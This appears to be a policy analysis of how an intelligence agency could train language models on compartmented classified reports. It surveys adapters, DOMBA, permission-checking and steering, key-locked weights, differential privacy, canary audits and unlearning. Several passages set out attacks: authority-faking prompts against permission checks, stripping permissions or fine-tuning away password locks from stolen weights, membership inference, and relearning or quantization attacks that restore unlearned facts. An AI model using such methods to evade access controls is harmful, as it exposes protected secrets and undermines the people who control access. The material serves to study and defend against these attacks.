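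If a document's label gives too many people access, the error is harder to undo in a trained model than in a retrieval system. Once someone corrects the label, a retrieval system that checks current permissions will stop showing the document to the wrong people. A trained model will still contain whatever it learned from the document, so the agency has to withdraw the model from people who shouldn't have that information or retrain it without the document.

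Large training sets almost always contain some labeling errors. If one label in 1,000 is too loose, a set of 5,000 reports has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one such error, and a set of 100,000 would contain about 100. The all-documents rule therefore firmly guarantees that users are cleared for every document as labeled, but gives a weaker guarantee that they are cleared for every secret in those documents.

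The Pentagon hopes AI can improve the labels. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, according to Lawrence. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that by 24 November the department was rolling out a new system for handling classified information.

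An Air Force notice in August described the existing process as one in which hundreds of officials use old software, error rates are high, over-classification is frequent and about 140 million pages are backlogged on paper. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, and that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI might make mistakes faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified items.

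For training, the kind of labelling error matters as well as the number. Human errors tend to be scattered, whereas software that fails to recognise a code name may mislabel every report that contains it. Models memorise repeated facts best, so a consistent error would give the wrong model the secrets it is most likely to memorise. Errors in original classification decisions would also spread to later documents. In 2017 there were about 840 derivative decisions for every original one, so one wrong entry in ACME could affect hundreds of documents.

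Faster declassification, one of the memo's aims, would make more reports available for widely shared models, which is a benefit if the new labels are right. An agency that plans to train on automatically labelled reports should measure how often the labels are too loose, separately from the overall error rate, because a system could improve its overall score just by correcting over-classification. Experts could check a random sample by hand. If they found no labels that were too loose among 3,000 reports, the agency could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 100 such reports in a training set of 100,000.

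## Keeping compartments separate within one model

Under the all-documents rule, about five people could use a model trained on all ten compartments. Building a separate model for each possible set of approvals is impractical. Ten compartments allow 1,023 sets (2¹⁰ − 1, excluding the empty set), and at 140 gigabytes each, the models would take up 143 terabytes. Each compartment belongs to 512 of those sets, so the agency would have to train 512 models on each report.

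Researchers have tried to use one system to serve people with different approvals. Some designs store what the model learns from each compartment in a separate part and load only the parts a user is cleared for. DOMBA runs two models side by side and suppresses whatever only one of them has learned. Other designs train one set of weights on everything, then teach or steer the model to withhold information a user isn't cleared to see.

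All of these methods can limit what someone learns by typing in questions, but they differ much more in what they protect once a thief has copied the system. A thief who copies the server's disks gets every stored file, but not encryption keys that the agency keeps elsewhere. An intruder who controls the running server also gets whatever the server has decrypted.

### One adapter for each compartment

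An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a larger model that stays unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the model multiplies its internal signals x by a large table of weights W, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, U and V:

output = Wx + UVx

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. U might have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and V 16 rows and 8,192 columns, so together they would contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only U and V. If the agency trained one adapter for each compartment, and each adapter had 1% as many parameters as the agency's model, each would take up 1.4 gigabytes and all ten would take up 14 gigabytes.

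When an analyst approved for compartments A and D signs in, the server looks up the approvals and loads the adapters trained on those two compartments. Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) proposed this arrangement for secret data in *SecureLLM*. Every weight used to answer the analyst then comes from either the public base model or training on data the analyst may read. No question can extract data from compartment H, because nothing trained on H is loaded. Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to whole models instead of individual adapters. Both approaches need correct labels, and this one also needs the server to load the right adapters.

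Later designs mostly change how the system picks adapters. *AC-LoRA* (2025) selects the permitted adapters whose training documents resemble the question, and combines their answers according to the degree of resemblance. It stores an embedding of the training documents with each adapter, and the agency would have to guard these embeddings as strictly as the text. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a secret key in the prompt selects the adapter, and people without a valid key get one trained to protect personal details. According to the paper, the key controls which adapter answers but not what that adapter has learned, and a stolen key works until the operator replaces it.

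Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tested separate adapters on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used five collections of public data, each divided into three to ten domains that stood for compartments. They asked the models questions about one domain with that domain's adapter loaded, and then with another domain's adapter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten domains, the share of exactly correct answers fell by up to about 50 percentage points with the wrong adapter.

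On a collection of medical questions, the wrong adapter did about as well as the right one because the researchers had used software to split similar articles into ten artificial domains, so training on one helped with the others. The access control was still working, which shows that a drop in accuracy is an unreliable way to check it. The researchers preferred membership inference, and one such test scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all five collections with the 8-billion-parameter model. This gives an auditor good evidence that the right adapter is active, but it also means that someone who steals the adapter can probably tell whether a particular document was in the compartment.

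At the rough limit of 3.6 bits per parameter, even a small adapter with 700 million parameters could store 2.5 gigabits. One compartment's reports contain only about 0.5 gigabits, so the agency should assume that each adapter has room to store all of its compartment's reports.

How well the adapters are protected from theft depends on how the agency stores them. It could encrypt each one with a different key, which that compartment's managers would keep on their own server. A thief who copied the model server's disks would then get only the public base model and ten unreadable files. But the server has to decrypt an adapter to use it. If one server handles every user, all ten adapters are probably in its memory on an ordinary working day, and an intruder could copy their 14 gigabytes faster than the 140 gigabytes of a full model. Running each adapter on a separate server would limit a break-in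 to one compartment. The agency could afford the ten copies of the base model this requires, but analysts approved for several compartments would need some way to combine the adapters.

### Separate modules inside the network

An adapter may be too small to learn a large new subject well. Other designs give each body of data a bigger block of its own within the network. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes FlexOlmo, from 2025, as built from modules that its developers trained independently and that an operator can include or leave out. A compartment's module protects against theft about as well as an adapter if it trains separately and the agency stores it under its own key.

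Training all the modules together is more efficient but weakens the separation. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, the virology module always changes, but the shared core changes only some of the time. The operator can later switch the module off. The researchers wanted to keep dangerous skills from most users while training only one model.

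The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. GRAM performed about as well as five separate models, each trained without the subjects it was meant to lack, and used a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted attempts to restore a missing subject by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, though a more determined attacker would use more data. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, the separation was better in larger models.

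The shared core is the problem for secrets because, in the main experiment, half of the training steps on restricted text also changed it. A thief who copied only the core, with every module removed, would still have weights trained on all ten compartments, and the agency would have to label the core as covering all ten. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text on a subject, which is a reasonable test for a skill such as virology but doesn't rule out that the core retains one source's name. Adapters on a frozen public model avoid this problem because training them never changes the shared weights.

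GRAM copes better with missing labels than adapters or filtered training data. With half the labels removed, the GRAM model predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. The figure was 85% for the other two methods, and lower is better. Once a module has specialised in a subject, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. This would help a company that wants to restrict a skill, but an agency shouldn't train shared weights on unlabelled secret reports at all.

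### Suppressing what only one model has learned

*DOMBA* lets users benefit from data they can't read. It divides the compartments into two halves and trains one model on each. Both models predict every word, and the system favours a word only if both assign it a high probability. This preserves general habits of writing, which appear in both halves, and should suppress a secret that appears in only one.

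The system can't simply take the lower of the two probabilities, because one model may be more confident in general than the other. It first divides each probability by that model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean over all possible words:

r(word) = p(word) / typical p

It then takes the smaller result for each word and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1:

combined p(word) = min(r₁, r₂) / (sum of min(r₁, r₂) over all words)

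Suppose the next word after "the source met his handler in" must be one of 100 cities. The first model was trained on the report and gives Vienna 90.1% and every other city 0.1%. The second model was not trained on it and gives every city 1%. The first model's typical probability is about 0.107%, and dividing by this gives an r₁ of 842 for Vienna and 0.934 for each other city. For the second model, r₂ is 1 for every city. The smaller of r₁ and r₂ is 1 for Vienna and 0.934 for each other city, which gives Vienna a combined probability of 1.07%. Averaging the two models' probabilities would give Vienna 46%.

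Vienna is still slightly more likely than the other cities in this example, so software that always chose the most likely word would print it. Normally, the cities that real text mentions much more often would rank first. Even so, the server should return only text, because exact probabilities might reveal the small excess in Vienna's probability.

An analyst approved for compartment A must still be able to learn what A contains. DOMBA therefore makes a separate version for each compartment. In the version for A, the model that was not initially trained on A is fine-tuned on it. Both models then contain A's secrets, so taking the minimum no longer suppresses them. The researchers did not test the method for users with access to several compartments.

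The DOMBA method was tested on 22,742 reviews of 50 films and 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish, with each film or dish treated as a compartment. The base model was a small one from 2018, chosen so that it wouldn't already know the films. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better for ordinary text. On new reviews of films the user was allowed to know about, perplexity was 41.6 for a model trained on everything, 42.5 for DOMBA and 54.2 for separate models for each film. Higher perplexity is safer for the names of cast members from films the user wasn't allowed to know about. On those names, DOMBA scored 1,127 and the model trained on everything scored 62.

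DOMBA still leaked some information. In a test of how well real secrets could be distinguished from decoys, where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.62 on the reviews and 0.54 on the recipes, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the model trained on everything. DOMBA greatly reduced leakage with little loss of usefulness, but its gain over separate models would probably be smaller with a current base model.

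The method also fails for any secret that appears in both halves. If four compartments hold the same cable and the agency assigns compartments to the halves at random, the chance that all four land in the same half is one in eight. Otherwise both models train on the cable, and taking the minimum doesn't remove it. The agency can keep compartments that share secrets together, but if compartment A shares a secret with B, B with C, and so on through all ten, it can't divide them safely. This is a serious weakness for an intelligence archive because important cables are widely copied.

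DOMBA gives no protection against a thief who copies both models, because the thief can run the first model alone and get "Vienna" with a probability of 90%. Keeping the models on separate servers would force a thief to break into both to get everything. The paper also suggests training a single new model to imitate the combined predictions, which would save computing power. An agency that deployed only the new model and kept the two originals offline might lose much less in a theft, though the researchers did not test this.

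### Models that learn or are steered to refuse

The most convenient approach is to train one set of weights on all the data and teach the model which users may access which information. SudoLM, an early example, uses a secret key in the prompt. Researchers have since built systems that handle many different permissions.

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out a permission check before it answers. The operator's instructions state which permissions the user holds. The model names the permission that the question requires, checks it against the user's permissions, and either answers or refuses. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of users with the right permission, the wrong one, or none. They used five datasets with 3 to 1,234 permission labels. In some datasets, the restricted information was in the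 weights, and in others it was in documents supplied with the question.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the checks lowered accuracy for authorised users from 68.2% to 67.8% on questions about hazardous science, which had three labels, and from 69.5% to 62.9% on general knowledge questions, which had 57. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts that faked authority, argued for an exception or demanded an unusual style. For users with the wrong permission, no attack on the hazardous-science questions succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. For users with no permission, up to 9.1% of attempts succeeded on the smallest model.

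Their version of SudoLM answered most questions from users who had the wrong permission, even without an attack. But they gave it permission labels in the operator's instructions instead of the secret key it was designed to use, so the comparison may be unfair.

Another approach adjusts the model's internal signals while it answers, without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues recorded the average signals for each of five company departments. Their software pushes the model's signals towards those of the user's department and away from the others, or stops the answer if the signals are too far off. In tests on three models with a set of 11,000 questions, attackers who impersonated someone from another department succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model with no access rules. Answers took 10% to 25% longer. The researchers did not fine-tune the models on secrets,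 so the experiment provides little evidence about how well this method would protect facts stored in the weights.

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used steering to stop models from revealing restricted documents in their context. They used about 16,000 documents from a medical management system, with four staff roles and four levels of access for each. Without access rules, Llama 3.1 8B revealed restricted details in 97% of cases. Writing the rules into the prompt reduced this to 9%, and steering reduced it to zero with little loss of accuracy. On a second model, leakage was 42% with written rules and 2.5% with steering. Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and present the method as an addition to ordinary access controls.

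None of these methods would protect a stolen model. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, the operator's software adds permissions to the prompt as a line of text, so someone running a stolen copy can add every permission. Steering is an extra step in the software that a thief can leave out. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that no attacker can tamper with the model or its policies. A model that requires a password is little better, because a thief can fine-tune it to answer without one. According to El Feghali and colleagues, experiments in 2024 showed that a small number of example answers was enough to do this.

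An agency should therefore label such a model with all ten compartments and protect it as if it had no permission checks. The checks are still useful among people who are cleared for all ten. For example, they could stop an assistant from putting a detail from compartment H into an email to a colleague who isn't cleared for H.

### Weights that work only with a key

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues described a tiered language model, a design that might keep private knowledge secret even if someone steals the weights. Without a secret key, the weights file works as an ordinary public model. The key lists pairs of components in different layers for the software to swap, affecting about 5% of the parameters. The swaps don't change the parameters' values, but the new arrangement forms a second model with the private knowledge.

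Swapping parts of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train the model from scratch in both arrangements, starting with public text. The developer then trains only the private arrangement on the private data, updating just the 5% of parameters that the key moves and penalizing any change in the public model's predictions. Training the private arrangement in one of every twenty steps added about 5% to the computation required.

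The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. They taught the smaller one 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The model recalled all of them with the key and none without it. The researchers then simulated a thief who had the weights and half of the biographies. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on that half for 100 passes, but it couldn't produce any of the other half. In another test, they applied random parts of the key, and recall stayed near zero until they applied more than 90% of it.

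These results are much better than any refusal method could achieve against a thief, but they come from testing three kinds of attack on small models. The training left traces in the weights, and a simple test could partly identify which components the key moves, though not how to rearrange them. Nobody has proved that finding the right arrangement is difficult, and the researchers say they haven't tried searching for it systematically.

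El Feghali and colleagues emphasise that the key is small, at about 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, while a comparable adapter would take up 1.9 gigabytes. But an organisation could encrypt the adapter, publish it next to the model and give authorised users a 32-byte key. Cryptographers have studied ordinary encryption for decades, so this looks like the safer choice for an agency that already has an adapter. With either method, the server needs the key to answer private questions, and an intruder who controls the server can take it. Changing the key afterwards won't protect a copy that the thief already holds.

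The design also fits classification levels better than compartments. The researchers built a version with three keys, where each higher tier includes everything in the tiers below it. Compartments have no such order, since someone approved for H may not be approved for A. Ten separate keys of the same size would also take up half the model's parameters. The agency started from a finished open model, so it would have to pay for a new model to use this design.

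### Questions that need more than one compartment

Separate adapters hold up best against theft, but they are weakest at connecting information from different compartments, which was the agency's reason for training on all of them. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested this by giving each compartment a database of two or three tables and an adapter trained on its layout. The model had to turn English questions into database queries, and some questions needed tables from two or three databases. A typical one asked for store managers in Texas who also taught certain classes. No adapter had been trained on such questions.

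Adding or averaging the adapters, the usual ways to combine them, worked badly. One method that did better runs the model separately with each permitted adapter and gives each possible next word its highest score from any of them. This is nearly the opposite of DOMBA's minimum, because the user is allowed information from any of the adapters. It suits database queries, where each table name comes from one compartment and the other adapters add nothing useful. It is less suited to weighing evidence from several compartments in the same sentence. The amount of computation also rises with the number of adapters, so an analyst with four compartments needs four runs for every word.

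Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways of serving a user with access to two domains: activating both adapters and averaging their effects, merging the two adapters beforehand, and training a new adapter on both domains' data. The table shows how many percentage points the share of exactly correct answers fell when the 8-billion-parameter model used adapters for the wrong domains. A larger drop means the right adapters contributed more.

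| Data | Domains | Both active | Merged | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous science | 3 | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| Graduate-level science | 3 | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| Short factual questions | 10 | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| News articles | 4 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Training on data from both domains gave the best results every time. With more than two domains, adapters that were active together interfered so badly that the model became almost useless, and merged adapters also got steadily worse. Adapters trained on the combined data still worked well with more than four domains. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM's modules, unlike LoRA adapters, could all be active together without losing accuracy, but GRAM's shared core remains a concern.

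Training one adapter on several compartments brings back the risk of aggregation, because the adapter can learn something that no single compartment reveals. If the agency trains a separate adapter on each of the five compartments with flying times from the unnamed airstrip, no single adapter can learn where the airstrip is. A user approved for all five compartments can load the adapters together, ask for the flying times and have the model calculate the location, but the model is unlikely to have worked it out in advance. An adapter trained on all five compartments together may have already learned the location, so its file needs all five compartments on its label and perhaps a higher classification level.

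Each combined adapter is also another file worth stealing. Suppose the agency's staff hold 40 different sets of approvals, with four compartments in each on average. The 40 adapters would take up only 56 gigabytes, but each compartment's reports would have been used to train 16 of them on average, and a thief seeking that compartment's information would need to steal only the least protected of those. The agency can reduce this risk by encrypting each file so that opening it requires the keys of every compartment it contains. To withdraw a report, the agency would still have to retrain every combined adapter that used it. With separate adapters, it would retrain only one, or delete that adapter if it had to withdraw the whole compartment.

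The five people approved for everything could have an adapter trained on all ten compartments. It would be a hundredth the size of the agency's original model and could hold much the same secrets, so it would need at least as much protection. Retrieval can combine reports from several compartments to answer one question without storing the combination in a file. The agency should therefore train a combined adapter only for a group that regularly has to connect the compartments it covers, and only if retrieval has proved inadequate.

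## Limiting, testing and removing what a model has retained

A model can retain only what its training data contains or implies, so the easiest protection is to remove secrets from the data before training. During training, the agency can limit how strongly each report affects the weights. After training, it can test what the model has retained and try to remove what it learned from any report that should have been excluded.

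### Cutting down the corpus

A model that helps write assessments rarely needs real names, passwords, encryption keys or exact coordinates, so the agency can remove these from the training data and supply them through retrieval when they are needed.

If names are replaced with codes and each person keeps the same code throughout the archive, the model may learn that source K-41 works in a port, has two daughters and visited Vienna in March, which could be enough to identify him. Using a new code in every report makes identification harder, but the model can then no longer learn how a source's reporting changed over the years.

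Software that looks for names also misses some. Suppose it catches 99% of mentions, and a source's name appears once in each of twenty reports. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one mention survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that removing some personal information from the training data could also lead a model to memorise details it had not memorised before. Adding personal information could increase memorisation of other personal information by up to about 7.5 times. The agency therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the data.

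According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that deleting exactly repeated passages from training data cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Near-copies also reinforce each other. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted invented 100-token passages in books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. A membership test scored 0.59 when a passage appeared once, 0.90 when it appeared ten times in identical form, and 0.87 when the copies differed from the original in four tokens. Tools that delete only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more can miss such near-copies if the changes are spread out.

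Software can find near-copies by cutting each document into short overlapping strings. The similarity S of two documents is the number of distinct strings they share, divided by the number found in either. Comparing every pair in an archive of a million reports would take 500 billion comparisons, so developers use MinHash, which gives each document a set of short fingerprints and compares only documents with matching ones. If the fingerprints come in r groups of b numbers, and a match in any group is enough, the chance of catching a pair is

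P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a setting with b = 13 and r = 20. It catches 99.7% of document pairs with a similarity of 0.9, 68% at 0.8, and only 3% at 0.6. That is enough to find a cable that another office has filed under a new heading, but not to find quotations. If a 5,000-character assessment quotes half of a 5,000-character cable, their similarity is about 0.33 and the method will almost never pair them. The agency therefore needs a separate search for shared passages.

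*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that removes exact copies first, uses MinHash to find likely near-copies, and then counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. Its developers accept some false matches for speed. An agency should be more careful, because two reports identical except for "Vienna" and "Geneva" may record a source's move from one city to the other.

How much a model memorises also depends on how much other text it trains on and in what order. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted passages and invented biographies up to 256 times each in the training data, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models memorised the same text less well when the rest of the corpus was larger, and could forget text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting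 sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it at the start of training.

Fine-tuning on secrets does the reverse, since the small secret corpus comes after all the public text. The agency could mix four tokens of public text with every token from its reports, which would take five times as much training compute, and then finish training on public text alone. This would probably reduce how much secret text the model reproduces verbatim, but it might not stop a thief, who can sometimes recover forgotten text by training the model further.

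### Limiting the effect of each report

Cleaning a corpus works only if somebody, or some program, recognises the secrets in it. Differential privacy doesn't require that, because it limits the effect of every training item, whatever the item says. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and any set S of possible finished models,

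Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one item can change the probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0 (a "pure" guarantee), including a report makes any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A thief who thought there was a 50% chance that the agency had trained on a certain report would never have grounds to be more than 73% sure, however long they studied the weights.

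The standard method changes the training step in two ways. For each report, the software calculates a list g of slopes, one for each parameter. If the length of the list, |g|, is greater than a limit C, the software scales it down, which is called clipping:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / |g|)

It then adds random noise before averaging over the batch:

new values = old values − η × (clipped g₁ + … + clipped g₈₀₀ + noise) / 800

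If C is 1, a report full of unfamiliar code names might have a slope list of length 40, and clipping would cut its effect to a fortieth. The noise, whose typical size is a fixed multiple of C, then makes it hard to tell whether that report was in the batch. The model can still learn common patterns because many reports push the parameters in the same direction, while the noise tends to cancel out over many steps.

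The guarantee covers one item, but a source may appear in twenty reports. To get from an archive with all twenty to an archive with none, someone has to remove twenty items, and each removal can multiply the probabilities by another e^ε. For k items, a pure guarantee becomes

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1 and k = 20, the total ε is 20, and the multiplier rises from 2.7 to about 485 million. The thief's suspicion could rise from 50% to near certainty without breaking the guarantee. This is the worst case the guarantee allows, and a real attack might achieve far less. But to guarantee a total ε of 1 for that source, the agency would have to train with an ε of 0.05 for each report.

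The agency could instead treat each source as one item and clip the combined effect of all the reports about that person. It would first need to know which reports concern the same source, and agencies often write reports to hide that. Treating a whole compartment as one item would match the access rules best, but a model that hardly depends on any one of ten compartments can't have learned much from them.

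### What differential privacy costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, at the time the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2. The model scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size and 6% for a GPT-2 model from 2019. Google tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation, though it had found some in every earlier Gemma model in the comparison.

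VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. One of the agency's reports has about 1,250 tokens, so it would fill parts of at least two sequences and its ε could be 4. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat separately. A nonzero δ also grows with the number of sequences. Under the general formula for groups, a secret spread over 13 or more sequences has no guaranteed protection at these settings, although a closer analysis of this training method might give a better result.

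Large batches reduce the loss of quality, because the same noise is spread over more items. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each, while the agency's entire corpus would fill only about 1.2 million sequences. Developers can't just add noise to an ordinary training plan. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports that the usual way of dividing computing power between model size and data is far from optimal under differential privacy, even when the privacy guarantee is very weak.

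The agency would be fine-tuning a public model, which should be easier to do privately than training one from scratch. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. They had it write articles from the titles and checked each claim. On recent AI topics, 32.9% of the claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Differential privacy removed most or all of that improvement, with 33.8% correct at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The private models wrote false claims in place of facts they had failed to learn.

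Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts. With an ε of 30, it learned a fact only if the fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. Larger models may do better, but differential privacy by design stops a model from learning rare facts, such as a fact about a source. It therefore suits a model that only has to learn style or common patterns, not one that users expect to remember individual reports.

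### Testing the finished model

Without a strong guarantee, the agency has to measure what the model has kept. The clearest test uses invented secrets, called canaries. Before training, testers write 1,000 sentences such as "The locker code for Project Heron is 481926", choose 500 at random and add them to the corpus. After training, they check where the model ranks each sentence's code among the million possible codes. By chance, a code would rank in the top ten once in 100,000 times. The 500 omitted sentences show how often the test raises a false alarm.

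*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a choice between two kinds of canary. Very unusual text comes close to the worst case because it affects training so strongly, while text that resembles the real data is a better guide to the risk for ordinary documents. Repeating a canary tests whether the model retains secrets that appear across a small group of documents. The agency should plant some canaries once and others twenty times, across several compartments. It could also plant flying times from five towns to a fictional airstrip and see whether the model works out the location.

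Testers can examine canaries, the invented facts they planted, without a clearance for any compartment, as long as they don't see the model's other answers. These facts might appear in real work, so the testers should choose subjects that no analyst will ask about and keep a list of what they planted.

Membership tests compare the model's errors on 10,000 real reports that it trained on with its errors on 10,000 that testers chose at random and held back from training. If testers used newer reports instead, the test might only detect that newer reports mention newer events. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that differences of this kind explain much of the success claimed for earlier tests. The held-back reports also must not be near-copies of training reports. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts near-copies as part of the training data, because the model has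 seen their content.

Testers should first try to extract the most widely copied reports and the ones that would do most harm if they leaked, using a version of the model without refusals or output filters. They also need to test a random sample to estimate how common leaks are. If they try 10,000 random reports and extract none, they can be 95% confident that the same attack would work on fewer than 3 reports in 10,000, which could still mean up to about 300 in the whole archive.

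Even this result applies only to the attack tested, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* warns that failing to extract a text is not evidence that the model never trained on it. A proof of differential privacy also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, if the software implements the method correctly. Tests are better at finding problems. For example, if the model reveals canaries that appeared twenty times but not those that appeared once, the agency should improve its removal of duplicates.

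### When the wrong report was included

If the agency trains a model on compartments A and B, then discovers that one of the reports came from H, it should immediately restrict the model to people approved for all three. It should then look for other reports in the corpus that repeat the same information. The Beam developers discard a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token strings in a test sample. The agency could search for passages from the H report in the same way, with a lower threshold to catch short quotations.

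There are four main ways to repair the model:

| Repair | Work required | What may remain of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the public base model | All the fine-tuning | Nothing, if every copy is out of the corpus |
| Retrain one shard | Only the part that trained on the report | Nothing, if no other part trained on a copy |
| Drop a module | Almost none | Nothing, if the shared weights never trained on it |
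| Approximate unlearning | A short extra training run | Unknown |

Retraining is the most reliable repair, and it would take this agency fairly little computation because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, call full retraining generally infeasible for modern language models, but they mean training from scratch. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so five passes through 1.25 billion tokens with 70 billion parameters take about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second per processor, that is about 1,800 processor-hours, or just over a day on 64 processors. Training a base model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 2,400 times as much computation.

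The new run has to start from the public base model or from a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) made before the report first appeared. Each pass covers the whole corpus, so the report first appears during the first pass, and restarting from a checkpoint saves less than a fifth of the work.

Sharding reduces the computation needed for the repair by dividing the data in advance. The agency trains a separate model or adapter on each part, called a shard, and combines the models' answers. With 100 equal shards, correcting one mistake means repeating 1% of the training. But each shard's model learns from only 10,000 reports, and combining 100 models takes a lot of computation and may work badly.

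If the agency trains a separate module or adapter for each compartment, it can switch off the affected one immediately and retrain it later. If the H report got into compartment A's adapter, analysts lose everything the adapter learned from A's 100,000 reports until the retrained one is ready.

### Whether unlearned facts come back

Approximate unlearning is meant to remove the report's effect without retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step by moving each parameter in the direction that increases the error on the unwanted text. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals when it processes that text. Most also train on data the model should keep, to limit damage elsewhere.

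To test whether unlearning has removed facts from a model or only made them harder to reach, researchers fine-tune the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then ask about others that can't be guessed from them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered 88% of the original accuracy this way. An ordinary unlearning method still gave poor results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a model with 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. The model answered 57.6% correctly before unlearning, 28.7% after it (guessing would give about 25%), and 54.6% after fine-tuning on related questions.

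Newer methods resist this attack better. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, and that further training restores those patterns first. When they changed weaker patterns instead and combined this with other techniques, accuracy rose only from 25.9% after unlearning to 31.6% after the same attack, with almost no loss of general knowledge. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Across five datasets and three models, its method reduced the probability of the unwanted answers after an attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five common methods did.

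Deeb and Roger also suggest that facts a model learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. That would help the agency, because its model learned all the secrets in fine-tuning. But these experiments measure averages over many facts, and the agency needs to know whether the particular facts in one report have been removed.

Unlearned facts can also return when an operator stores the model's parameters at lower precision, which many do to save memory. With 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 values. Suppose those values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.0312 to 0.0335. Both round to 0.03, so rounding undoes the change. With 8 bits, the values are about sixteen times closer together, and the two numbers round to different values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models at 8 bits behaved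 much like the full-precision versions, while those at 4 bits tended to recover forgotten knowledge.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, measured how many questions a model could answer again after apparently forgetting the answers. After three models were trained to forget by gradient ascent, rounding their weights to 4 bits brought back 78% to 86% of the answers to simple questions. With one newer method, rounding brought back no answers on the largest model (32 billion parameters), but 91% returned when the researchers sampled its replies at random instead of always taking the most likely word. Answers that required several steps of reasoning often returned at a higher rate than answers to simple questions. No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

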